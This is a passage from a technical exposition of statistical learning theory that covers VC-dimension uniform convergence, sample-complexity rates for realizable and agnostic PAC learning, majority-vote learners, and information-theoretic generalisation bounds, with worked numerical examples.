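Most of the excess comes from the exponent, which is nε²/8 instead of 2nε². The ghost-sample step halves the tolerance, and comparing two noisy averages doubles the width of the interval in Hoeffding's inequality. Each of these multiplies the required sample size by four. The factor in front of the exponential multiplies it by roughly four again, mainly because the union bound ignores the overlap between thresholds that differ on only one of the 2n inputs.

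Recent papers tighten individual steps. *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026) replaces the final use of Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation that has an explicit error bound. Hoeffding's bound can be loose. Suppose n = 1,000, ε = 0.1, and a classifier errs on exactly one example of every pair. The probability that the coin flips make the two samples' error rates differ by more than ε/2 = 0.05 is about 0.11, but Hoeffding's bound is 0.57.

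*A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (2026) considers a related inequality where the allowed gap depends on the true error. It traces that inequality's factor of 4 to the ghost-sample step and describes how a different argument lowers it to 3/2 in one direction and 1 in the other. Lowering the factor has a limited effect on sample sizes. If it were 1 in the theorem above, thresholds would still need about 10,350 examples. The next section covers proofs with a better dependence on n.

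The older inequality relies on the order of the real line, but the proof of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem uses only a count of labellings. The same proof therefore covers rectangles, halfspaces and every other class of finite VC dimension.

### The consequence for empirical risk minimisers

Suppose that Δ(S) ≤ ε, and let ĥ be the output of any ERM. For every h in ℋ,

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ L̂(h) + ε ≤ L(h) + 2ε.

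The first and last steps use the bound on the gap, once for ĥ and once for h, and the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical error in the class. So the true error of ĥ is within 2ε of the lowest true error in the class.

If the best threshold has a true error of 0.10 and ε = 0.1, its empirical error is at most 0.20. The ERM's output has an empirical error no higher than that, so its true error is at most 0.30. It reaches 0.30 only if the sample overstates the best threshold's error by 0.1 and understates the chosen threshold's error by 0.1. To guarantee a true error within 0.1 of the best, the theorem must be applied with ε = 0.05, which requires about 50,900 examples.

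The argument also holds for approximate minimisers, which matters because finding an exact one can be computationally hard. If the empirical error of an algorithm's output is within η of the lowest in the class, then by the same inequalities its true error is within 2ε + η of the lowest true error in the class.

Even the best hypothesis in the class may have a high error. Suppose that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 exactly when x lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The best threshold is t = 1/4, which mislabels the top quarter of the inputs. With a large sample, an ERM for thresholds will have a true error close to 0.25, and more data can't bring it below 0.25. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this 0.25 the approximation error. They call the rest, which comes from choosing a threshold based on a limited sample, the estimation error. Uniform convergence controls only the estimation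 error. Replacing thresholds with intervals removes the approximation error in this example, but intervals have a larger growth function.

### Any selection rule, including a malicious one

The proof requires no assumptions about the learning algorithm. The event Δ(S) ≤ ε depends only on the sample, and when it occurs, every hypothesis in ℋ has a gap of at most ε. The bound therefore holds for whichever hypothesis in ℋ the algorithm chooses, whether the algorithm is deterministic or random, and even if it doesn't minimise anything.

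The bound holds even if the threshold is picked by an adversary who knows the distribution D, sees the whole sample, has unlimited computing power and wants the most misleading empirical error. With 11,544 examples, the probability that the adversary can find a threshold whose empirical and true errors differ by more than 0.1 is at most 5%. The same bound covers a rule that encodes a message in the threshold's trailing digits.

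The guarantee also covers repeated use of one sample. An analyst can try a thousand thresholds, choosing each based on the results of the last, and all thousand empirical errors are reliable at once with the same 95% probability. Choosing hypotheses after looking at the data is therefore no longer a problem, as long as every candidate belongs to the class.

This freedom has two limits. The guarantee for thresholds does not cover the memorising algorithm, because that algorithm is improper. The analyst must also fix the class before seeing the data. Someone who tries thresholds, then intervals, and keeps whichever fits better is choosing from the union of the two classes, and has to use the growth function of that union.

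### The measurability condition

The theorem bounds the probability that at least one classifier has a large gap. That event is a union of one event per classifier. A union of countably many events always has a probability, but an uncountable union may not. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assume that Δ(S) is measurable, meaning that events such as Δ(S) > ε have probabilities. This is true for thresholds because every threshold classifier is a limit of classifiers with rational t, and there are only countably many of those.

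Without such a condition, the consequence for ERMs can fail completely. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (de Arruda Campos, Fernandes and de Oliveira Rodrigues, 2026) gives a counterexample on the interval from 0 to 1. It uses a very long chain of sets of probability zero, each containing the ones before it, whose union does not have probability zero. The class consists of the two constant classifiers and, for each set in the chain, the classifier that answers 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. Because the sets are nested, the class gives 2n points at most 2n + 1 labellings, just like thresholds, and its VC dimension is 1.

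Their algorithm outputs the earliest set in the chain that contains every sampled input with label 1. If no set does, it outputs the constant 1, and if no input has label 1, it outputs the constant 0. It is proper and consistent. Suppose that every label is 1. Whenever all the sampled inputs lie in the union of the chain, the output has an empirical error of 0 and a true error of 1. For a suitable distribution, these samples have outer probability one at every sample size, meaning that no event of probability below one contains them all.

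The swapping step fails here. We can rank each point of the union by the first set in the chain that contains it. For any fixed x, the points that rank no higher than x form a set of probability zero, so a fresh point x′ should almost surely outrank x. By the same reasoning, x should almost surely outrank x′. These conclusions contradict each other because the event "x′ outranks x" has no well-defined probability. The proof relies on swaps preserving probabilities, so it doesn't apply.

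Mark Durst and Richard Dudley published the idea behind this construction in 1980, and Anselm Blumer and colleagues adapted it to learning in 1989. Both versions assumed the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. The 2026 construction needs only those axioms. It shows that one consistent algorithm fails, but leaves open whether some other algorithm learns the class.

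Ordinary classes meet the proof's measurability requirement. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, finds that the proof in the realizable setting needs only one kind of event to have a probability, namely that some classifier's error on the ghost sample exceeds its error on the training sample by at least ε/2. Gupta proves that this event has a probability for well-behaved input spaces, such as the real line or k-dimensional space, whenever the classifier's answer is a measurable function of the input and a list of parameters together. Thresholds, intervals, rectangles and halfspaces all meet this condition. The proof assistant Lean has checked the paper's main results.

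## How many examples are needed, and when the condition is necessary

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem required 11,544 examples for thresholds, while a sharper argument required only 738. Constants depend heavily on the method of proof, so researchers usually compare guarantees by their rate, meaning how the sample size grows with d, 1/ε and 1/δ. The sample complexity of a class is the smallest n at which some algorithm, for every distribution, has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a classifier whose true error is within ε of the lowest in the class. This goal is usually called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

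### The agnostic rate

Together with the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the theorem gives a sample size of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, credit Michel Talagrand's work of 1994 with removing the factor ln(1/ε). Uniform convergence then needs only order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

The improvement comes from chaining, which replaces the single union bound over all labellings with a series of smaller ones. For thresholds, chaining starts with a short list of widely spaced cut-offs and repeatedly makes the list twice as fine. Each refinement doubles the number of thresholds but halves the number of inputs on which a threshold disagrees with its nearest neighbour in the previous list. Differences that involve fewer inputs fluctuate less, so the longer lists add less and less to the total gap. Step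 j contributes an amount proportional to √(j/2ʲ), and the sum of these amounts stays bounded however many steps there are.

No algorithm, proper or improper, can improve on this rate in general. Suppose that the class shatters d equally likely inputs, and that the label of each is a coin toss with a probability of heads of either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Determining which way one coin is biased takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. A sample of n examples contains only about n/d tosses of each coin, so n must be of order d/ε². In the agnostic setting, therefore, learning requires as many examples as uniform convergence, up to a constant factor, and every ERM achieves the optimal rate.

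### Why 1/ε² becomes 1/ε

The square of ε comes from the noise in an average. The empirical error of a classifier with true error p typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n) on n examples. If p is near one half, reducing this difference to ε takes about 1/(4ε²) examples.

In the realizable setting, an ERM chooses only among classifiers that make no mistakes on the sample. It can return a classifier with true error above ε only if such a classifier happens to make no mistakes on the sample. For a classifier fixed in advance, the probability of this is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is small once n is a few times 1/ε. With ε = 0.1 and 50 examples, it is about 0.005. On the same 50 examples, the empirical error of a classifier with true error 1/2 still typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.07.

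The ghost-sample proof carries this over to a whole class. Suppose that a classifier makes no mistakes on S and k mistakes on S′. Those k mistakes lie in k different pairs, and every one of the k coins must have put the mislabelled example into S′, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Taking k of at least nε/2 and adding up over labellings gives

P[some h in ℋ has L̂(h) = 0 and L(h) > ε] ≤ 2 τ(2n) · 2^(−nε/2)

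for n ≥ 8/ε. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) states this bound with (2en/d)ᵈ in place of τ(2n). The exponent now contains ε instead of ε². For thresholds with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 291 examples are enough, compared with the 50,900 that the general theorem needed to bring an ERM's true error within 0.1 of the best.

For thresholds, a direct argument gives an even smaller number of examples. A consistent threshold has a true error above ε only if the sample has no points in a stretch of probability ε immediately to the left or right of the true cut-off. The probability of this is at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ, so 36 examples suffice.

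Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1989 that every ERM learns a realizable class from a sample of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. The known lower bound was smaller, of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) traces the two parts of this lower bound to two papers from 1989.

Blumer and colleagues proved the part with δ. If two classifiers disagree only on one input of probability slightly above ε, the sample misses that input with probability about e^(−εn), and the algorithm then can't tell which classifier is right. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Michael Kearns and Valiant proved the part with d. Their proof uses d shattered inputs, one with probability 1 − 8ε and the others sharing the remaining 8ε equally. Of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, about (d − 1)/4 fall on the rare inputs, so on average at least three quarters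 of the rare inputs stay unseen. If the labels are set by fair coin tosses, any algorithm mislabels half of the unseen inputs on average, so its expected error is at least 3ε.

The gap of ln(1/ε) between the two rates stayed open until Hanneke constructed an algorithm that matches the lower bound.

The table shows the sample sizes for d = 10 and δ = 0.05, using natural logarithms. It leaves out all constants, so the numbers are useful for comparing rates but not for planning a study.

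| Guarantee | Order of the sample size | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic, single union bound | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² | 2,600 | 490,000 |
| Agnostic, chaining (optimal) | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | 1,300 | 130,000 |
| Realizable, any ERM | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | 260 | 4,900 |
| Realizable, best algorithm | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | 130 | 1,300 |

### Between the realizable and agnostic settings

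Many real problems are nearly realizable, meaning that the lowest true error in the class, L*, is small. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives a uniform bound that tightens as a classifier's true error falls. The bound shows that ERMs improve as L* shrinks, but for small L* an ERM's excess error can still be √ln(1/L*) times the optimal excess error.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed this loss with an improper algorithm that is optimal for every value of L*. The sample size it needs is of order

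(d + ln(1/δ)) · (L*/ε² + 1/ε).

The first term dominates when L* is larger than ε, and the second when it is smaller. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1,300 for L* = 0, 2,600 for L* = 0.01 and about 14,000 for L* = 0.1, again ignoring constants. The constant in the theorem's error bound is 200 million, so the theorem establishes the rate but not how many examples are needed in practice.

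The 1/ε² rate can occur even when labels are not noisy. Ben-David and colleagues study labels given by a fixed function of the input that may lie outside the class. If members of the class can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs, as thresholds on the real line do, the required sample size is still at least of order ln(1/δ)/ε². If no two members disagree on more than K inputs, it grows only like 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, with a multiplier that grows like the cube root of K. Their algorithm for this case memorises the labels of the sampled inputs and uses an ERM for all the others.

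### Why an empirical risk minimiser can miss the optimum

*Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* explains slow ERMs with the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, all with label 0. The class contains the classifier that always outputs 0 and, for each input, the classifier that outputs 1 on that input and 0 on all others. Its VC dimension is 1.

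Suppose an ERM answers 1 at one of the missing inputs whenever the sample doesn't contain all 100. Its true error is then 0.01. The error falls below 0.01 only when the sample contains every input, which takes 519 draws on average, or about five times 1/ε. With 1/ε inputs instead of 100, the average number of draws grows like (1/ε) ln(1/ε), which accounts for the extra logarithm.

The tie-breaking causes this, since an ERM that prefers the constant 0 makes no mistakes. However, *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) shows that for some other classes, no proper algorithm can avoid the logarithm. For halfspaces, the support vector machine avoids it. This is an ERM for realizable samples that chooses the separating boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization*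 that its expected true error in k-dimensional space is at most 2(k + 1)/n.

### The one-inclusion graph

Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Warmuth found an improper algorithm that avoids the logarithm in expectation for every class. It predicts the label of one fresh input at a time:

1. Put the fresh input together with the n sampled inputs, and list all labellings that the class gives to these n + 1 inputs.
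2. Draw a graph with one vertex for each labelling, and join two labellings by an edge if they differ on exactly one input.
3. Give every edge a direction, using only the inputs and not their labels.
4. Look for the labellings that agree with the n known labels. If there is only one, it settles the prediction. If there are two, they share an edge, and the algorithm follows the arrow.

To bound the error, imagine hiding each of the n + 1 labels in turn. The algorithm gets a hidden label wrong exactly when the corresponding edge points away from the true labelling, so its total number of mistakes is the number of arrows leaving that vertex. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any group of vertices has at most d times as many edges as vertices. By a standard matching theorem, it is then possible to choose the directions so that at most d arrows leave any vertex. The fresh input is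 equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the expected error is at most

d/(n + 1).

For thresholds, the graph is a path, because moving the cut-off past one input changes one label. If every arrow points towards the labelling with more ones, at most one arrow leaves each vertex. The algorithm then predicts 1 everywhere between the last 0 and the first 1, and its expected error with 99 examples is at most 1%.

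A small expected error doesn't rule out occasional large errors. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the algorithm was also optimal with high probability, but later work disproved this. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes the counterexample, in which the error for some classes and some choices of arrows is at least of order d/(δn) with probability δ. At δ = 0.01, d/(δn) is 100d/n, whereas the optimal rate is of order (d + ln 100)/n, where ln 100 is about 4.6.

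Mathiasen and colleagues adapt the graph to the agnostic setting by directing the edges between all possible labellings, including those the class can't produce. A labelling may have more outgoing edges the farther it is from the class.

### Majority votes

Hanneke's algorithm trains ERMs on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. Kasper Green Larsen showed in 2023 that bagging, a common heuristic that draws each part from the sample at random with replacement, is also optimal. Aden-Ali and colleagues study the simplest version, Majority-of-Three, which splits the sample into three equal parts, runs the same ERM on each, and takes a majority vote of the three classifiers.

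In the example with 100 inputs, suppose the ERM picks at random among the inputs it has not seen. A single ERM trained on 300 examples still has an unseen input to pick, and so is wrong at one input, about 99% of the time. Three ERMs trained on 100 examples each are also wrong at one input each, but any two of them pick the same input with probability only 1/100. Their majority vote therefore makes no mistakes at least 97% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the ERM always picks the lowest-numbered unseen input, because at least two of the three then pick the same input about half the time.

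The general proof uses the same idea. The vote is wrong at x only if at least two of the classifiers are wrong there. If each one errs at x with probability p(x), two independent ones both err with probability p(x)². An ERM can't often be wrong throughout a region of high probability, since its sample would contain many examples from that region. So the inputs where p(x) is about 2⁻ⁱ have total probability at most of order i·2ⁱ·d/n. Multiplying by p(x)² gives i·2⁻ⁱ·d/n, and summing over i gives an expected error of order d/n.

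Keeping the three parts separate matters. Hans Simon earlier proposed training the second classifier on two parts of the sample and the third on all of it. Aden-Ali and colleagues show that this variant can lose a factor of order log log(n/d), even though its classifiers are trained on more data.

They proved that Majority-of-Three is optimal in expectation and conjectured that it is also optimal with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, with an error bound of 10⁷(d + ln(1/δ))/n. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this bound falls below 1 only after 130 million examples.

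### Where a finite VC dimension is necessary

Given the measurability condition, a finite VC dimension is sufficient for uniform convergence over all distributions, and therefore for PAC learning by any ERM. It is also necessary for both.

If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size n, the class shatters some set of 2n inputs. Let these inputs be equally likely, and let a fair coin toss decide each one's label before the sample is drawn. Whatever the labels are, some member of the class fits them all, so the problem is realizable. The sample contains at most n of the inputs, and any algorithm mislabels each of the others with probability 1/2. Its expected error, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore at least 1/4.

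So at least one way of labelling the 2n inputs gives the algorithm an expected error of 1/4 or more, and its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This holds for every n, so no sample size is enough for ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.1. The argument also covers randomised and improper algorithms. Uniform convergence fails on the same set of inputs, because the class always contains a classifier that is right on the sampled inputs and wrong on all the others. The training error and true error of that classifier differ by at least one half.

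The hard distribution in this argument changes with n. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that VC bounds therefore describe an envelope around the learning curves of individual distributions, and that a single curve may have a quite different shape.

A class can be learnable without uniform convergence when its classifiers may leave some inputs undefined. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, counts an undefined answer as a mistake and proves that a class of VC dimension d is still learnable at the usual agnostic rate, although ERMs may fail. For example, suppose the earlier classifiers, which answer 1 on a finite set and 0 elsewhere, are instead undefined wherever they answered 0. The VC dimension is now 0, because no classifier ever answers 0. When every label is 1, an ERM can still fail by choosing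 a classifier that answers 1 only on the sampled inputs. But an algorithm that always outputs the constant 1 does at least as well as every member of the class, without any data.

### Where it is not necessary

If the distribution is known in advance, uniform convergence can hold for a class of infinite VC dimension. For example, the class of all classifiers on the real line has infinite VC dimension, but if the input is the roll of a die, only six inputs ever occur, so there are effectively 2⁶ = 64 classifiers. The union bound for finite classes then gives uniform convergence with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 from 393 examples. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis found the necessary and sufficient condition for uniform convergence under one fixed distribution, which is that the expected logarithm of the number of labellings of the n sampled inputs, divided by n, tends to 0 as n grows. In the die example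 the logarithm never exceeds ln 64, so the ratio does tend to 0.

A single algorithm can also generalise regardless of the class it is meant to learn. Suppose the class is again all classifiers on the real line, now with an arbitrary distribution, and the algorithm outputs whichever constant classifier, 0 or 1, makes fewer mistakes on the sample. Because it chooses between only two classifiers, 220 examples are enough for its empirical error to be within 0.1 of its true error with 95% probability. But it does not learn the class. If half the inputs have label 1, its true error is one half, and its empirical error is close to that.

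### Large neural networks

For large neural networks, VC bounds are valid but usually vacuous, meaning they allow any error rate. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), they grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters, which often exceeds the number of examples. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) considers a network with 45 million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. If the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters, the bound on the gap between training and true error is about √(45,000,000/60,000), or 27, but this gap can never exceed 1. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, explain that a uniform bound over all parameter settings must cover networks that memorise noise, even if training never reaches them. The newer bounds in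 their survey cover only the networks that training reaches. Since that set depends on the sample, many of these bounds include an extra term measuring how strong the dependence is, such as a form of mutual information.

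## Measuring what an output reveals: mutual information and conditional mutual information

Uniform convergence gives a guarantee for a whole class at once. An alternative is to study one algorithm and measure how strongly its output depends on the sample. If the dependence is weak, the output's empirical error should be almost as reliable as that of a classifier chosen in advance. Mutual information makes this idea precise, but it is infinite for some very simple learning rules. A conditional version introduced in 2020 avoids that problem.

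### Selection bias and the generalisation gap

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study analysts who look at their data before deciding which result to report. The analyst could report any of m statistics φ₁, …, φₘ, whose true means are μ₁, …, μₘ, and T is the number of the one chosen. If the tails of each statistic are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average bias of the reported result satisfies

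|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ √(2 I(T; φ₁, …, φₘ)).

Suppose that 1,000 statistics are independent standard normal noise and the analyst reports the largest. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the mutual information between the choice and the statistics is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, and the bound on the bias is 3.72. The actual bias is the average value of the largest statistic, about 3.24. If the analyst instead reports one of the ten largest at random, the information drops to ln 100 and the bound to 3.03. For a statistic chosen in advance, both the information and the bias are zero.

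A learning algorithm also selects among statistics, namely the empirical errors of the classifiers it could output. Russo and Zou assumed that there are finitely many candidates. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, removed that restriction and stated the bound in terms of the whole sample. For the 0-1 loss it reads

|E[L(A(S)) − L̂(A(S))]| ≤ √( I(A(S); S) / (2n) ),

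where the average is over samples and over any randomness in the algorithm. Steinke and Zakynthinou quote it in the looser form √(2I/n), which is twice as large.

If an algorithm chooses among a million thresholds, its output has an entropy of at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, so it can't reveal more than that about the sample. With 1,000 examples, the expected gap is then at most 0.083.

### The Donsker–Varadhan inequality

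The proof compares two probability distributions P and Q through their relative entropy,

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ln(P/Q)],

which is the average under P of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities or densities. Mutual information is a special case: I(Y; Z) is the relative entropy between the actual joint distribution of Y and Z and the one that they would have if they were independent. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds for every function f:

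E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[eᶠ].

To derive it, we move the relative entropy to the left side, which becomes the average under P of ln(eᶠ·Q/P). The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so this is at most ln E_P[eᶠ·Q/P], which is at most ln E_Q[eᶠ].

Xu and Raginsky take P to be the joint distribution of the output and the sample. In Q, the output comes with a fresh sample that had no influence on it. Let f be t times the gap between true and empirical error, for some t > 0. Under Q the classifier is independent of the sample, and the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality gives ln E_Q[eᶠ] ≤ t²/(8n). Therefore

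t · E[gap] ≤ I(A(S); S) + t²/(8n).

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(8n·I) gives the bound. Using −f in place of f covers gaps in the other direction.

The bound also suggests a way to design algorithms. Xu and Raginsky add a penalty to the empirical error for the information the output reveals about the sample. They replace this penalty with an upper bound, chosen so that the best algorithm for the new objective does not depend on the unknown D. That algorithm is the Gibbs algorithm, which outputs h with probability proportional to Q(h)·exp(−βL̂(h)), where Q is now a distribution over classifiers fixed in advance. At β = 0 its output does not depend on the data, and as β grows it behaves more like an ERM. Its output reveals at most 2β nats about the sample.

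For k thresholds and a uniform Q, the expected true error of the Gibbs algorithm exceeds the lowest in the class by at most (ln k)/β + β/(2n). With n = 10,000 and β = 400, this bound is 0.037 for a thousand thresholds and 0.055 for a million. The bound grows with k, although the VC dimension stays at 1.

### One real number can carry infinite information

Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and a rule always places its threshold at the first sampled input x₁. The first k binary digits of x₁ are equivalent to k fair coin tosses, and the threshold reveals all of them. The mutual information between the threshold and the sample is therefore at least k bits for every k, so it is infinite.

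The rule's empirical error is still reliable. The other n − 1 examples are independent of the threshold, so on average the rule's error on them equals its true error. Only the first example can bias the empirical error, and it makes up 1/n of the sample. The expected gap between empirical and true error is therefore at most 1/n, even though the bound is infinite.

Steinke and Zakynthinou note that even the average of a sample of normally distributed numbers has infinite mutual information with the sample. The narrower quantity that Russo and Zou use doesn't help with thresholds either. As t moves along the line, the empirical error of hₜ jumps at each sampled input, so the empirical errors together reveal all the inputs.

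Xu and Raginsky suggest limiting the information by rounding the output to one of a finite list of values. Rounding thresholds to a grid of 1,024 values caps the information at 10 bits. But if all the inputs lie between two neighbouring grid points, the rounded threshold gives them all the same label and may be wrong on half of them. A finer grid has the same problem when the inputs are packed more tightly.

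### Lower bounds for thresholds

Bassily and colleagues proved that a broad family of algorithms has the same difficulty. Take thresholds on the domain {1, …, N}. For every proper and consistent algorithm, randomised or not, and every sample size n, there is a realizable distribution for which the algorithm reveals at least a constant times

(log log N)/n² bits.

The distribution depends on the algorithm.

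For a deterministic algorithm, the proof uses samples made up of n − 2 copies of the input 1 with label 0, then an input i with label 0 and a larger input j with label 1. The algorithm must output a threshold above i and no higher than j. These outputs go into a symmetric N × N table, with i in the i-th place on the diagonal. If N = 2ᵐ, some row contains at least m + 1 different values.

The proof is by induction, so suppose the claim holds for tables of size 2ᵐ and take one of size 2ᵐ⁺¹. Its top left quarter has a row with m + 1 different values, none above 2ᵐ. By symmetry, its bottom right quarter has a column with m + 1 different values, all above 2ᵐ. Extend the row and the column until they cross. If the value at the crossing is at most 2ᵐ, it is new to the column, and otherwise it is new to the row. Either the row or the column therefore has m + 2 different values. If it is the column,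 the same values also appear in a row, because the table is symmetric.

About half of the different values in this row, r, lie on one side of the diagonal, say in columns to the right of column r. The distribution D gives most of its probability to the input 1, about 1/(2n) to r, and another 1/(2n) spread evenly over about m/2 columns with different values. A sample has the required form with probability of order 1/n². For such a sample, the output identifies which of the m/2 inputs was drawn, which takes log(m/2) bits. Since m is log N, the result follows.

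The bound is weak for finite domains. If N = 2⁶⁴, log₂ log₂ N is 6, and with 100 examples the formula gives 0.0006 bits before the constant. On an infinite domain, however, the bound implies that no proper and consistent algorithm can keep the information it reveals below a fixed limit for all distributions.

Nachum and colleagues removed the factor 1/n² in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018), so the bound is of order log log N at every sample size. They extended it to higher VC dimensions by joining d threshold classes, each on its own part of the domain, and showing that the information roughly adds up across the parts. In Haghifam and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, for every d and every n ≥ 2d² there is a class of VC dimension d on a finite domain X for which every proper and consistent algorithm reveals information of order at least d log log(|X|/d)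 on some realizable distribution.

The theorem concerns particular classes of dimension d, and other classes are much easier. Bassily and colleagues consider classifiers that output 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere. This class has VC dimension 1, but an ERM that picks at random among the consistent classifiers reveals at most 2 bits when n is at most N/2.

For thresholds, the same random choice reveals at most log log N bits plus a constant, so the improved lower bound has the right order of growth. For 64-bit numbers, this is about 7 bits. An ERM that outputs the smallest input with label 1 can reveal far more, about 55 bits for 1,000 uniformly distributed inputs, because its output is an exact data point.

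Bassily and colleagues left open whether an improper or inconsistent algorithm could do better. Roi Livni and Shay Moran answered this in 2020. According to Haghifam and colleagues, they showed that for every algorithm that learns thresholds on {1, …, N}, there is a realizable distribution for which either the true error is large or the mutual information grows with N. So mutual information cannot explain why thresholds on the real line are learnable, even though 36 examples are enough for a true error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability.

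### Two ways around the lower bounds

The lower bounds need a distribution tailored to the algorithm. Bassily and colleagues show that if the algorithm is given the distribution of the inputs, but not the labelling rule, every class of VC dimension d has a proper, consistent and deterministic learner that reveals only on the order of d log(n + 1) bits, a bound that no longer depends on the size of the domain.

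The learner prepares a sequence of finite lists of classifiers before seeing any data. For every classifier in the class, list k contains one that disagrees with it on at most a fraction 1/(n + 1)ᵏ of inputs. The learner outputs a consistent classifier from the earliest list that has one. For thresholds with uniform inputs and n = 100 examples, a grid of 10,201 cut-offs includes one within 1/20,402 of the true cut-off. That cut-off fits all 100 examples at least 99.5% of the time, so the output nearly always carries at most about 13 bits.

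Bassily and colleagues point out that we can't always combine these separate learners into one randomised learner that reveals little for all distributions at once. Thresholds are a counterexample, although von Neumann's minimax theorem might seem to guarantee such a learner.

Xu and Raginsky analyse a method that needs no prior knowledge of the distribution. It splits the sample in two and uses the inputs in the first half to list one classifier for each labelling the class can give them. It then outputs the listed classifier with the lowest error on the second half. For thresholds and 1,000 examples, the list has at most 501 members, so once the first half is known, the output carries at most ln 501, or about 6.2 nats, of information about the second half. The expected gap between the chosen classifier's true error and its error on the second half is therefore at most √(6.2/1,000), or about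 0.079, on any domain.

The output may still carry infinite information about the first half, for instance if the listed thresholds are data points. This does not weaken the bound, which depends only on the information the output reveals about the second half given the first.

### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou apply this kind of conditioning to the ghost-sample construction. Draw 2n examples independently from D and arrange them in n pairs. Together they form the supersample Z. For each pair, toss a fair coin Uᵢ to decide which of the two examples goes into the training sample S. The n examples left over are the ghosts. The conditional mutual information (CMI) of an algorithm A under D is

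CMI_D(A) = I(A(S); U | Z),

where U stands for all n coins. In words, it is what the output reveals about the coins, on average, to an observer who has already seen all 2n examples. The distribution-free version takes the worst supersample instead of an average one:

CMI(A) = sup over z of I(A(S); U), where the supersample is fixed at z.

Suppose every label under D is 0, and the algorithm outputs the smallest input with label 1, or the constant 0 if there is none. On samples from D it always outputs the constant 0, so CMI_D(A) = 0. Other supersamples make the output depend on the coins, so the distribution-free CMI is positive.

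Mutual information measures how well someone could reconstruct the sample from the output alone, whereas CMI measures how well they could recognise it among 2n candidates. Recognising one example reveals the result of one coin flip, which is 1 bit of information however many digits the example has. With continuous inputs, the rule that places its threshold at x₁ has infinite mutual information but a CMI of exactly 1 bit. An algorithm that reveals k of its examples and nothing about the others has a CMI of k bits. The n coin flips have a total entropy of n bits, so CMI cannot exceed n bits, or n ln 2 nats.

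The two measures are closely related. The output depends on the supersample and the coins only through the training sample, so the chain rule gives

I(A(S); S) = I(A(S); Z) + I(A(S); U | Z).

CMI is therefore never larger than mutual information. The difference is the information the output reveals about which 2n examples were drawn, which is infinite for the rule that outputs x₁.

Rounding or otherwise processing the output can't increase its CMI, by the data-processing inequality. Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove that if two algorithms with independent internal randomness run separately on the same sample, the CMI of the pair of outputs is at most the sum of their individual CMIs.

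This sum rule can fail badly if one algorithm receives the other's output. Let n = 1,024, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The first algorithm reports whether each of the first ten inputs is above or below one half, which reveals at most 10 bits. The second algorithm receives the sample and a string of ten such answers. It prints the whole sample if the string matches the first ten inputs, and nothing otherwise. Any string fixed in advance matches with probability 1/1,024, so the second algorithm reveals about 1 bit. If the string is the first algorithm's report, it always matches, and the second algorithm reveals all 1,024 bits.

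### An example with three pairs

Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and the supersample consists of the pairs (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.8). The inputs 0.2 and 0.4 have label 0, and the other four have label 1. The algorithm outputs the smallest training input with label 1. The coins select one of eight equally likely training samples.

| Training inputs | Ghosts | Output threshold | Ghosts mislabelled |
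|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
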